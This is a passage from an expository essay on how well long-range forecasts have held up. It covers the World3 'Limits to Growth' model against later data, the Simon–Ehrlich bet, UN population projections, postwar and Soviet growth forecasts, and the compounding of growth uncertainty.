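Nordhaus's own result, however, depends on the optimistic assumption that producers can always replace a scarce resource with enough labour and capital. If they instead need some minimum amount of it for each unit of output, and technology does not reduce that minimum, output must eventually shrink as fast as the supply of the resource. He called this one of four "lethal conditions", along with food production that depends on fixed land, population that grows whenever incomes rise, and pollution that builds up in proportion to output. He found all four in World3,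 but accepted that any of them could in principle hold in the real world, and concluded that only evidence could settle the dispute.

His main evidence was prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price should rise, which encourages people to use less, look for more and develop substitutes. In the United States, coal and oil prices fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 relative to wages between 1880 and 1970. Major metal prices also fell over the long run, though most of these declines stopped around 1970. This is good evidence that technology had outpaced depletion for a century, but weak evidence against the standard run, in which 95 per cent of resources remain in 1970 and serious scarcity comes later.

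The modellers could also cite their chromium model, but it does little to support a projected collapse of the whole economy. In that model, which includes prices and substitution, the mines still close, but users of chromium survive by switching to other materials. World3 can't represent such a switch as an escape from scarcity, because it has only one combined resource.

Prices give much less protection against pollution, since firms often pay nothing for the damage they cause. Nordhaus agreed that markets would not solve such problems by themselves. Stavins added that overshoot and collapse is a realistic danger for some wild species, whose numbers can keep falling towards extinction after hunting stops. The economists' case is therefore stronger against the standard run, where resource depletion causes the collapse, than against the runs where pollution causes it.

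*Beyond the Limits* described a stable world with an industrial output of $350 per person and the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus objected that $350 was about a fifty-eighth of average income in the rich countries. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to an income of about $1,900 in 1990, which was still too low by a factor of 11.

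Nordhaus forecast slower growth rather than the collapse the modellers projected. He combined estimates for fuels, minerals, land, greenhouse warming and pollution control, and concluded that these factors would together reduce annual growth in output per person between 1980 and 2050 by about 0.3 percentage points, from 1.6 per cent to 1.3. Fuels accounted for half of the reduction. He called the figures extremely tentative, and they left out problems such as tropical deforestation.

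Martin Weitzman, another economist who commented on the paper, expected much the same slowdown, but with less confidence. He pointed out that economists themselves had once believed in limits to growth. The classical economists thought that scarce land would eventually halt growth, and Keynes was among those who expected people to have enough. Later economists abandoned both ideas, and Weitzman saw no reason why economists could not change their minds again.

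## Has the world followed the Limits to Growth projections?

The world followed the standard run fairly closely while both were growing, but it has not followed the downturn. In the standard run, industrial output per person falls sharply from about 2015, whereas actual output per person was still rising ten years later. How much this counts against World3 depends on whether only the date was wrong or the mechanism was wrong too.

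### The first thirty years

Graham Turner of CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, made the first systematic check. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), he compared data for 1970–2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, a second that combined many technical improvements, and a third that added limits on population and industry. He started in 1970 because the modellers had already fitted World3 to earlier years. The table shows how far each run was above or below the data in 2000.

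| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | +5% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5 to +30% | +35 to +80% | +45 to +90% |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5% | 0 to +30% | −10 to +20% |
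| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

Turner treated a gap of up to 20 per cent as within the uncertainty of the data, and on that test the standard run clearly did best. Its perfect result for population was partly luck, because it overestimated both births and deaths and the two errors cancelled out.

He also compared how fast each quantity was changing in 2000, with a looser tolerance of 50 per cent. The standard run failed this test for the death rate, resources, pollution and some of his measures of services.

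World3 projected the population in 2000 more accurately than two simple baselines. Extending the growth rate of the 1960s would have given a figure about 10 per cent too high, and extending the population in a straight line would have given one about 7 per cent too low. Assuming that the birth rate would stay at its 1970 level gives an error of about 50 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for World3, so World3's skill on births was roughly 0.7. The same assumption for the death rate gives a figure about 40 per cent too high. World3 did no better, so its skill on deaths was about zero.

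### What a good fit can show

Turner argued that because the model is interconnected, a serious flaw in one part would probably spoil the fit elsewhere. A match across many variables is therefore some evidence for the whole model. But errors can also offset each other, as they did with births and deaths. Turner accepted that full confirmation would require either a collapse or good evidence that the model's thresholds are right.

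A more basic difficulty is that the runs he compared all still showed growth in 2000. Suppose one forecaster expects output to grow by 2 per cent a year indefinitely, and another expects the same growth until 2020 and then a fall of 2 per cent a year. Their forecasts for 1970–2020 are identical, so fifty years of data can't show which is better. By 2030 the second forecast is a third below the first, so data for that year would easily distinguish them.

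The standard run's mechanism is hard to test early. In World3, obtaining resources takes a steady 5 per cent of capital until about half the original stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the stock is left. Data from the steady period can't show whether the steep rise will happen.

### Measuring resources and pollution

Statisticians don't measure "non-renewable resources" or "persistent pollution" as World3 defines them, so anyone who tests the model has to choose substitute measures. For resources, Turner counted only fuels and assumed that other minerals would not run short. His estimates of the original stock ranged from 60,000 exajoules, which left out most coal, to 150,000, which was based mainly on coal. Subtracting the same consumption up to 2000 from each leaves 76 per cent of the low estimate and 91 per cent of the high one.

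The high estimate closely matches the comprehensive-technology run, in which resources are practically unlimited, while the low one is nearer to the standard run. Whether the world seemed to be heading for a resource-driven collapse therefore depended largely on how much coal one expected people to burn. Even on the low estimate, Turner's extrapolation put the first noticeable rise in extraction costs at about 2030, well after the downturn in the standard run.

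He measured pollution by the carbon dioxide added to the air since 1900. By 2000 this was 2.7 times its 1970 level, while pollution in the standard run had more than tripled. Branderhorst later used plastic as well as carbon dioxide, and pollution in the model was 59 per cent too high compared with carbon dioxide and 20 per cent too low compared with plastic. Neither figure is much evidence about a coming collapse, because pollution in World3 does serious harm only at many times these levels.

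### Which scenario fits best?

Branderhorst's work began as a master's thesis at Harvard and appeared as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She compared ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version of World3, using data that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. She expected the standard run to fit best, but it was among the closest for four variables, compared with seven for the comprehensive-technology run, six for the run with double the resources and three for the stabilised world.

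Those counts add up to far more than ten because the runs often tied. Most of the runs differ little before 2020, so Branderhorst called her results preliminary. The two best-fitting runs also end differently, with a collapse in the run that doubles resources and a milder decline in the run that assumes comprehensive technology.

The resource curve should differ between the standard run and the run that starts with twice the resources, but Branderhorst reported the same curve for both. This is hard to explain, because a doubled stock used at about the same rate should lose only half as large a share.

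Her figures for recent change are more informative than her counts. For each variable, she took the model's change over the last five-year interval, subtracted the actual change, and divided the result by the actual change. A forecast of no change would score −100 per cent on this measure. She did not calculate World3's skill against that baseline, but it equals 1 minus the absolute value of World3's error, expressed as a fraction.

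| Standard run, 2004 version | Error in level | Error in change | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −42% | 0.6 |
| Death rate | +12% | −109% | −0.1 |
| Food per person | −13% | −230% | −1.3 |
| Industrial output per person (two measures) | −1%, −11% | −123%, −90% | −0.2, 0.1 |
| Human welfare | −3% | −125% | −0.3 |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +593% | −4.9 |

The model's levels match the data well, but apart from population its changes are about as inaccurate as assuming no change, or worse. Any figure below −100 per cent means that the model and the world moved in opposite directions. For instance, food per person fell in the run 1.3 times as fast as it actually rose. Recent changes are a better test than levels of whether a downturn has begun, because levels reflect decades of growth in both the model and the world, and for several series Branderhorst had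 also scaled the data to match the model in 1990 or 2000.

One five-year interval is not much evidence, and the food data ended in 2013, two years before the model value Branderhorst compared them with. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model run had begun to decline and the world had not. As a partial exception, Branderhorst noted that the number of undernourished people had been rising since 2015, even though average food supply had not fallen. World3 uses world averages, so it can't represent food failing to reach the people who need it.

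### The 2015 date

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended his earlier comparison to 2010 and concluded that, on the data alone, the world economy appeared to be on the cusp of collapse. He reported that in the standard run, industrial output per person begins to fall in about 2015, the death rate begins to rise in 2020, and population begins to fall in 2030, by half a billion a decade. His industrial data ended in 2007, so they could not show whether output was about to fall.

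The Australian economist John Quiggin commented in 2014 that this was "a pretty big call to be making" with 2015 less than four months away. He reposted the comment the following September in *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin 2015) to reopen the discussion.

The first of Turner's dated predictions was clearly wrong. According to United Nations figures, manufacturing output per person rose by about 16 per cent between 2015 and 2023, and world industrial production kept growing faster than population in 2024 and 2025. The death rate did rise in 2020 and 2021, but Covid-19 was the cause, and by 2023 it had returned to about its earlier level.

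The third date, 2030 for the start of population decline, is still ahead but looks very unlikely. In the mid-2020s about 132 million people were born each year and about 62 million died. For that to happen, deaths would have to more than double, births fall by more than half, or both change a great deal. The UN's 2024 projections put the population peak in the 2080s.

### Wrong date or wrong mechanism?

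A defender of World3 can answer that the original authors never trusted the dates, and that the collapse is merely late. To assess that, we need to look at the mechanism directly. Turner tried to do so using the *energy return on investment*, the energy that a fuel supplies divided by the energy spent on obtaining it. If machines in the resource sector use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, then

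share of capital used to obtain resources ≈ 1 ÷ energy return

Estimates for oil at the time ranged from 10 to 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10 per cent. The share in World3 is similar when half the resource remains, and Turner took the match as evidence that the mechanism of collapse was already visible.

That claim is too strong. A share of 5 to 10 per cent is at or near the flat part of the curve. The standard run collapses because the share later rises to 50 per cent or more, which by the same formula means an energy return of 2 or less. Actual investment is far below that level. In 2025 the world spent about $1.1 trillion on oil, gas and coal, roughly 4 per cent of its total investment in buildings, equipment and infrastructure. Including mining for metals would raise the share, but not nearly enough to leave the rest of industry short of capital.

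Turner tested the effect of new techniques that make unconventional oil and gas, such as shale, easier to extract. He held the share of capital devoted to extraction near its current level until only about a tenth of the resource was left. In this simulation, collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. Growth resumed after a small pause around 2015, output dropped rapidly from about 2030, and population fell from about 2035.

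So far, this version has fit events better than the standard run has. If it is right, the 1972 team identified the correct mechanism but got the date wrong. But the revision also shows how easily a failed date can be moved, so anyone who defends this version should accept its new date. If the capital share has not begun to climb by the late 2030s, the depletion explanation will have failed by its own standard.

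The mechanism could also fail if people stop needing the scarce resource. In his first paper, Turner observed that replacing fossil fuels with solar power would be broadly the same as having unlimited resources in World3. The standard run would then no longer apply, and any collapse would have to come from another limit, such as pollution or farmland.

### Castro's objection

Turner first announced a coming collapse in a 2012 article in the journal *GAIA*. R. Castro replied in the same journal that such arguments were premature if they rested on simulation models, citing World3's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. In the best-known demonstration of this sensitivity, published in 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three of the model's inputs by 10 per cent each from the simulated year 1975 onwards, and the population collapse disappeared. In one version they raised the amount of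 capital needed per unit of output and the share of output that people consume, and shortened the life of industrial capital.

The invented economy with 100 units of capital can show why such modest changes matter. At the start it invests 7.9 units a year and loses 5 to wear, so capital grows by 2.9. Suppose that people consume 40 per cent of output. Raising this to 44 per cent cuts the share left for investment from 25 to 21 per cent. If each unit of output now takes 3.3 units of capital instead of 3, and capital lasts 18 years instead of 20, growth becomes

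95 ÷ 3.3 × 0.21 − 100 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.5

Three changes of 10 per cent have removed more than four-fifths of the growth, because growth is a small difference between two large flows.

Turner reran the 1976 experiment and found that collapse still happened, but later. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades before it fell. He said the critics had unknowingly created something close to the stabilised world, in which people restrain their consumption. He also said that an over-sensitive model could not have matched forty years of data, because the modellers had calibrated all its parts together and each part constrains the others.

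His first reply is good, but it supports Castro's main point. If a 10 per cent error can delay the collapse by decades, nobody can use the model to say collapse is imminent. The second reply is weaker because the match covers only the years of growth, when many different settings give similar results.

Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, measured the model's sensitivity to its inputs more thoroughly by running the 1972 version a million times. They drew the inputs for each run at random from ranges based on the original data, or on an assumed error of up to 20 per cent where data were scarce. The standard deviation of population was 43 per cent of its average. In some runs population peaked above ten billion, about three billion more than in the standard run. The standard run's peak was therefore a little over seven billion, which the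 world's population has already passed, reaching 8.2 billion in 2025.

Most of the runs nevertheless rose and fell in much the same way. Of a sample of one hundred, two grew slowly throughout with no collapse, and one stayed low for the whole two centuries. Heath and colleagues concluded that the trends were stable, though the levels were unreliable. This supports the 1972 team's claim that wrong numbers would affect when a collapse happened more than whether it happened. It can't show that World3's equations are right, for example in treating all resources as a single stock, because all million runs used the same equations.

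### The recalibrated model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues at the Cologne Institute for Renewable Energy looked for the settings that would make the 2004 version of World3 best fit eight data series. They allowed 35 settings to vary. Their program tried a range of values for each one, kept the single change that most improved the fit, and repeated the process until the gains became negligible.

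They measured the fit by dividing the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data. The weighted total of these results was 18 per cent lower than in the standard run, but the fit did not improve for every series.

| Error (lower is better) | Standard run | Double resources | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
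| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted total | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For food, industry, pollution and resources, these errors compare yearly growth rates. A forecast of no growth in food per person would have an error of 1 if actual growth were perfectly steady, and somewhat more if it varied. All three versions of World3 therefore have little or no skill at predicting food growth.

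Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to an impossible 102 per cent. The time needed to develop land for towns and industry drops from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. With this many settings to adjust, a program can improve the fit without describing the world more accurately.

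The recalibrated run still ends in overshoot and collapse. Nebel and colleagues dated the collapse to between 2024 and 2030 and attributed it to resource depletion. They summarised the main effect of recalibration as higher peaks that come a few years later. This is true of food and population, but industrial output peaks higher and earlier than in the standard run, and pollution peaks about fifty years later.

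That cause is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on the original resource stock, and the data barely determine how large that was. In the main result, the stock is 30 per cent larger than in the standard run. A search that started from the standard amount ended slightly below it. Another that started from double the standard amount ended between those two results, with a slightly better fit than the search from the standard amount. All these searches produced a collapse, but the group warned that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon".

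Nebel and colleagues estimated that industrial output would peak at about the time they were writing, and they saw possible signs of a turning point in the data. Human welfare had fallen after 2019, the death rate had risen in 2020, and an index of education had dipped in 2021. These changes coincided with the pandemic, and the researchers acknowledged that World3 can't reproduce such short shocks. Human welfare has since risen above its 2019 level.

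Industrial output had not turned down in 2024 or 2025. Food supply per person was close to 3,000 kilocalories a day in the early 2020s, compared with about 2,700 in 2000, and the 2025 cereal harvest was the largest on record at about three billion tonnes. The predicted window lasts until 2030, so the recalibrated run has not yet failed on food or population. It has been less accurate so far on industry, which is supposed to fall first and bring down the others.

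### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

A test's start and end dates can matter as much as the forecast. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted price of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would not rise over ten years. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal. By 1990 the real price of the basket had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

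Many people took Ehrlich's loss of the bet as proof that *The Limits to Growth* was wrong. Branderhorst points out that none of its authors made the bet, and that World3 does not model individual commodities. She also notes the common objection that Ehrlich would have won over a different ten years. Copper prices alone show how much the result depends on the period chosen.

| Period | Real price of copper | Winner on copper alone |
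|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | down about a quarter | Simon |
| 1990–2000 | down by nearly half | Simon |
| 2000–2010 | roughly tripled | Ehrlich |
| 2010–2020 | down about 30 per cent | Simon |
| 1980–2020 | down about 10 per cent | Simon, narrowly |

Someone who tested Ehrlich's and Simon's views in 2010, using prices from the previous decade, would have concluded that Ehrlich was right. Over the full forty years, the price of the metals showed little overall change, which supports neither steadily growing scarcity nor steadily growing abundance. Metal prices swing with booms, recessions and the opening of new mines, and the rise after 2000 owed much to construction in China. These swings can hide a slow trend for a decade or more, so the result of a ten-year bet on prices depends mostly on their timing.

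## How accurate were long-range forecasts of population and economic growth?

Keynes, Kahn and Wiener, and the World3 team all relied on figures for future population and economic growth. Over thirty or forty years, demographers have usually projected the world's population to within a few per cent. Economists have made much larger errors in forecasting economic growth.

### How demographers project a population

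Most demographers use the *cohort-component method*, which follows each age group through time. As Keilman explains in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998), the UN's demographers divide a country's people by sex and five-year age group. They then apply assumed death rates, birth rates and net migration to project the population five years later, and repeat the calculation until they reach the target date.

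Suppose a country has 1,000,000 women aged 20 to 24. If 0.5 per cent of them die in the next five years, and 15,000 more women of that age arrive than leave, the number aged 25 to 29 at the end will be

1,000,000 × 0.995 + 15,000 = 1,010,000

If each woman has 0.1 children a year on average, the group will have about 500,000 children over the five years. These children and those born to women in other age groups, minus any who die, become the new group aged 0 to 4.

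Total population is fairly easy to project because most of the people it will include are already alive. Suppose demographers expect a country to have 120 million people in thirty years, 70 million of them alive today and 50 million born in the meantime. If a fifth fewer are born, the population will be 110 million and the projection will be 9 per cent too high. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world projections, about half of the people alive in the late 1990s should still be living in 2050.

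### The UN's projections for 2000

The UN's forecasts of 1951 and 1954 ran only to 1980 and were too low, partly because their starting figure for China's population was about 100 million too low. Later forecasts extended to 2000. The table compares some of them with two estimates of the world's population in 2000, the 6.06 billion that the National Research Council used and the current estimate of about 6.15 billion.

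| Year of projection | Population in 2000 (billions) | Error against 6.06 billion | Error against 6.15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6.28 | +3.6% | +2.1% |
| 1963 | 6.13 | +1.2% | −0.3% |
| 1968 | 6.49 | +7.1% | +5.5% |
| 1973 | 6.25 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
| 1980 | 6.12 | +1.0% | −0.5% |
| 1990 | 6.26 | +3.3% | +1.8% |
| 1996 | 6.09 | +0.5% | −1.0% |

The National Research Council found an average error of 2.8 per cent and thought it somewhat surprising that every projection was too high. Measured against the current population estimate, the errors in the table average 1.8 per cent, and three of the seven projections are slightly too low. The projections had all seemed too high partly because the earlier estimate of the actual population was too low. Such revisions are common. The UN changed its estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

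These small errors don't always show skill. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, and its population grew by roughly 1.8 per cent a year in the 1950s. At that rate it would have reached about 6.1 billion in 2000, which is at least as close to the actual population as the UN's figure. The 1968 projection has the largest error in the table but was more skilful. Growth had sped up by then, and extending the 1960s rate would have missed by nearly twice as much, so the UN's skill against that baseline was nearly a half.

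### Where errors cancelled and where they did not

Keilman found that the 1958 forecast overestimated the world's birth rate by an average of 0.55 percentage points between 1950 and 1990, and its death rate by 0.70 points. Over forty years, these errors would multiply the projected population by

births alone: e^(0.0055 × 40) ≈ 1.25

deaths alone: e^(−0.0070 × 40) ≈ 0.76

both together: e^(−0.0015 × 40) ≈ 0.94

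The forecasters underestimated how quickly birth and death rates would fall. Their forecasts of both rates were off by about a quarter, but the errors partly offset each other, leaving a combined error of about 6 per cent. By the late 1980s their birth rate was further off than their death rate, so the projected population was growing too fast. This helped it catch up with the actual population and slightly exceed it by 2000.

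Errors for different countries offset one another in the world total. According to the National Research Council, population projections made between 1974 and 1992 were off by an average of 4.8 per cent per country after five years and 17 per cent after thirty, whether too high or too low. Over twenty years, the average error was 19 per cent for countries with under a million people and 4 per cent for those with 100 million or more.

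Migration explains much of the error in forecasts for individual countries. Demographers correctly predicted the direction of net migration in only 60 per cent of cases, and they didn't foresee the sudden movement of workers to the oil-rich states. These errors cancel out in the world total, because anyone who leaves one country arrives in another. Bad starting data caused some of the other large errors. For example, Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million.

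Population forecasts were least accurate for the youngest and oldest age groups. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN overestimated the number of children under 5 by 12 per cent and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by the same percentage. Birth rates had fallen unexpectedly and old people were living longer. For people aged 15 to 64, errors in the major regions stayed within 2 per cent.

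Demographers made the opposite mistake in the Soviet Union, projecting too many people over 65 because they expected life expectancy to rise. Instead, it stagnated after 1970 and fell for men. A forecast could therefore look accurate on total population but miss a serious change in how a society was faring.

### Projections for this century

The UN has revised its projections for this century both up and down. Its 1998 revision put the world population in 2050 at 8.9 billion, and the next put it at 9.3 billion, as the Population Reference Bureau (2001) reported. The 2024 revision puts it at about 9.7 billion.

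The UN's 2024 revision projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*. The UN put the chance of a peak this century at about 80 per cent, a major change from its view a decade earlier. One reason is low fertility in China, where the UN expects the population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

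Others expect world population to peak earlier. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a paper predicting a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women worldwide now have at most about 2.2 children each, which may already be too few to replace the parents' generation. They found no country where the long decline in fertility had clearly ended.

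The UN's figure for 2056 is almost a tenth higher than theirs, a larger gap than any error in the table for 2000. The UN has tended to overestimate births in the past, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure. But that tendency isn't reliable, because the UN's 1998 revision was too low for 2050 if either the 2000 or the 2024 revision is right.

Uncertainty about births matters more the further ahead demographers look. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a November 2026 study that covers 200 countries and territories up to 2300. Nobody alive today will be alive then, so the cohort-component method will have lost its main advantage.

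### What economists expected after the Second World War

The economic historian Robert Fogel reviewed growth forecasts in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* (Fogel 2005). Many American economists had feared *secular stagnation*, a lasting weakness of demand that would keep unemployment high. Alvin Hansen had argued in 1938 that stagnation was likely because the frontier had closed, population growth had slowed, and new technology required less investment than before.

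The fear spread as the war ended, when about 21 million soldiers and defence workers, out of a labour force of some 60 million, needed new jobs. But the recession of 1945 lasted only eight months, and unemployment was below 3 per cent by 1953. The stagnationists were clearly wrong if they expected another depression. Fogel notes, however, that their main question was whether the economy would need high government spending to avoid permanent unemployment. Federal spending stayed well above its pre-war share of the economy, so that was never tested.

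In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many people feared that rapid population growth would choke development in poor countries. Demographers' theory of the *demographic transition* predicted otherwise, because it held that birth rates follow death rates down after about twenty years. Fogel recalled that leading demographers were declaring the theory dead around the time fertility began to fall rapidly. Between 1970 and 2003, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.8 to 1.7 in China and from 5.4 to 3.1 in India. World food supply per person rose by 24 per cent between 1961 and 2000, although the population doubled.

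Economists also failed to foresee the growth of East Asia. Even in the 1970s, when they knew incomes there were rising, many thought the growth was a fluke that couldn't last. The table gives Fogel's figures for total output and the annual growth rates they imply.

| | Output in 1999 as a multiple of 1950 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 46.8 | 8.2% |
| South Korea | 38.9 | 7.8% |
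| China | 25.6 | 6.8% |
| Japan | 16.1 | 5.8% |
| India | 8.1 | 4.4% |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 2.4% |

Fogel concluded that the post-war forecasts had all been too pessimistic, and he made bold forecasts of his own. In about 2000 he forecast that China would be buying 45 million cars a year by 2025, and by 2004 he suspected this was too low. The actual figure was under 30 million. He did better with his forecast that by 2030 China and Southeast Asia would together produce more than the United States and the five largest European economies combined. This already appears to be true when output is adjusted for price differences between countries, but it is still far from true at market exchange rates.

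### The Soviet Union in American textbooks

Some forecasts were too optimistic. Fogel recalled that guessing when Soviet income per head would overtake American income was a popular game in the 1960s and 1970s. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the best-selling textbook of the period, made the same kind of forecast for total output. *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* (Levy and Peart, 2006) traces that forecast through three editions, and Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) adds the overtaking dates forecast in 1980.

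| Edition | Overtaking date if American growth is slow | Overtaking date if American growth is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 |

The dates for the first three editions assume the fastest Soviet growth Samuelson thought possible. Slower growth would make overtaking later still. But Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) points out that in the 1961 graph even the lowest Soviet growth rate was above the highest American one.

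The graph starts in 1960 with American output at twice the Soviet level. If Soviet output grows faster by a gap g, it catches up after

t = ln(2) ÷ g

The dates 1984 and 1997 therefore imply that Soviet growth would exceed American growth by about 2.9 and 1.9 percentage points a year. Even at the lower rate, Soviet output would have risen from 50 to about 60 per cent of the American level by 1970. The 1970 edition again started its projection with Soviet output at half the American level, so readers could have seen from the book's own figures that the Soviet Union had not caught up. A rival textbook by Campbell McConnell put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963, with growth two to three times as fast, and still put it at half in 1990, a year before the Soviet Union dissolved.

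### Why the error persisted

In the 1967 edition of his textbook, Samuelson blamed slow Soviet growth on bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week, and he repeated the weather and the working week in the 1970 edition. These excuses did not change the model economists were using, which assumed that the Soviet and American economies were about equally efficient and that Soviet planners invested a larger share of output, so Soviet output had to grow faster.

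Even if the economies had been equally efficient, higher investment would not have been enough. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so more investment raises growth only temporarily. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the share of output invested eventually multiplies output per worker by √2, or about 1.4. A country that started at half the American level would reach about 70 per cent of it. To catch up through investment alone, it would have to quadruple the share it invested.

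Levy and Peart suggested in 2006 that textbook writers were reluctant to give up the forecast because economists had only one model of central planning, and if that model failed, economics itself would seem to have failed. They offered this as a hypothesis, with three editions of Samuelson's textbook as anecdotal evidence.

Levy and Peart (2011) compared more books in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further left than Samuelson and McConnell but mostly avoided the error. They described Soviet institutions in more detail and relied less on a simple model, which suggests that the model contributed more to the error than political sympathy did. Bryan Caplan replied in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, on his blog Bet On It, that the comparison also needed some strongly right-wing authors. He expected ideology to matter more in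 a wider sample. The sample is too small to settle whether the model or ideology mattered more.

Forecasters who overestimated Soviet growth could not reasonably blame a lack of information. The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) that specialists widely recognised the Soviet slowdown by the mid-1960s, and that American newspapers reported it. In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had risen only from about 48 per cent of the American level in 1961 to 51 per cent in 1969. If that ratio had kept growing at the same annual percentage rate, Soviet output would have matched American output in about 2058.

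Kontorovich (2001), in *Economists, Soviet Growth Slowdown and the Collapse*, found that economists persistently predicted too much Soviet growth and failed to foresee that it would virtually stop in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Recognising a slowdown is easier than predicting how far it will go, so specialists could have known that growth was falling but expected each time that it would fall no further.

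Official forecasters have made similar mistakes more recently. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, found that forecasters often expect countries that have just grown quickly to keep doing so. Long-term forecasts by International Monetary Fund and World Bank staff were more optimistic than past experience justified. This helps to reconcile the Soviet case with that of Fogel's pessimists, who had just lived through the Depression, since forecasters in both cases expected the recent past to continue.

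### How growth errors compound

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the level of output if it lasts long enough. The table shows the factor by which the forecast level would be wrong.

| Error in annual growth | After 10 years | After 33 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.10 | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| 2 percentage points | 1.22 | 1.92 | 7.24 |

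Population also compounds, but demographers have made much smaller errors in its growth rate. The UN's 1968 projection, the least accurate in the table for 2000, missed the annual growth rate by only about 0.17 percentage points. For the Soviet economy to overtake the American one by Samuelson's 1961 dates, its annual growth rate had to be higher by at least ten times that amount, but it grew hardly any faster.

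Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated how uncertain growth is over most of a century. Their median for world output per head was 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Output per head in 2100 would then be

one standard deviation below: 1.010^90 ≈ 2.4 times the 2010 level

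at the median: 1.021^90 ≈ 6.5 times

one standard deviation above: 1.032^90 ≈ 17 times

If the distribution is roughly normal, the outcome still has about a one-in-three chance of falling outside this sevenfold range. By that standard, Keynes's four- to eightfold range was bold. A forecaster who was as uncertain as Christensen and colleagues, and whose best estimate was in the middle of Keynes's range, would have seen only about a one-in-four chance of the outcome falling within it.

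Booms and recessions can't explain so much uncertainty, because they largely average out. If growth varied independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points, its ninety-year average would have a standard deviation of only 2 ÷ √90, or about 0.2 points. Most of the uncertainty must therefore be about the long-run rate itself. Müller and Watson allowed for this in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (2016), which calculated ranges for American growth over 10 to 75 years, by assuming that average growth could drift or return only slowly to its old level. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) offers alternative ranges for many of the same series. Both methods have little data to work with, because the post-war record is too short to contain two separate fifty-year periods.

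Climate economists now look even further ahead. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses projections of population, output and emissions for about 300 years, the period in which most of the discounted damage from today's emissions would occur. These projections replace five scenarios that ended in 2100 and that critics thought too narrow. They give probabilities rather than a single path, and account for how population, output and emissions affect one another. Over 300 years, an error of one percentage point in annual growth changes output by a factor of about 20.

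## Did social theorists foresee changes in institutions and politics?

Forecasters can extrapolate population and output from past figures. No such figures exist for who will own industry, who will govern or whether a state will survive, so social theorists have had to base these forecasts on a causal mechanism. Four of their forecasts became famous: Joseph Schumpeter's prediction of socialism, Daniel Bell's post-industrial society, the theory that East and West would converge, and Randall Collins's prediction that the Soviet Union would break up.

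### Schumpeter on the survival of capitalism

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist at Harvard, asked whether capitalism could survive and answered, "No. I do not think it can." In the passage quoted in Econlib's *Can Capitalism Survive?*, he argued that its success would undermine the institutions that protect it. He did not expect capitalism to fail economically.

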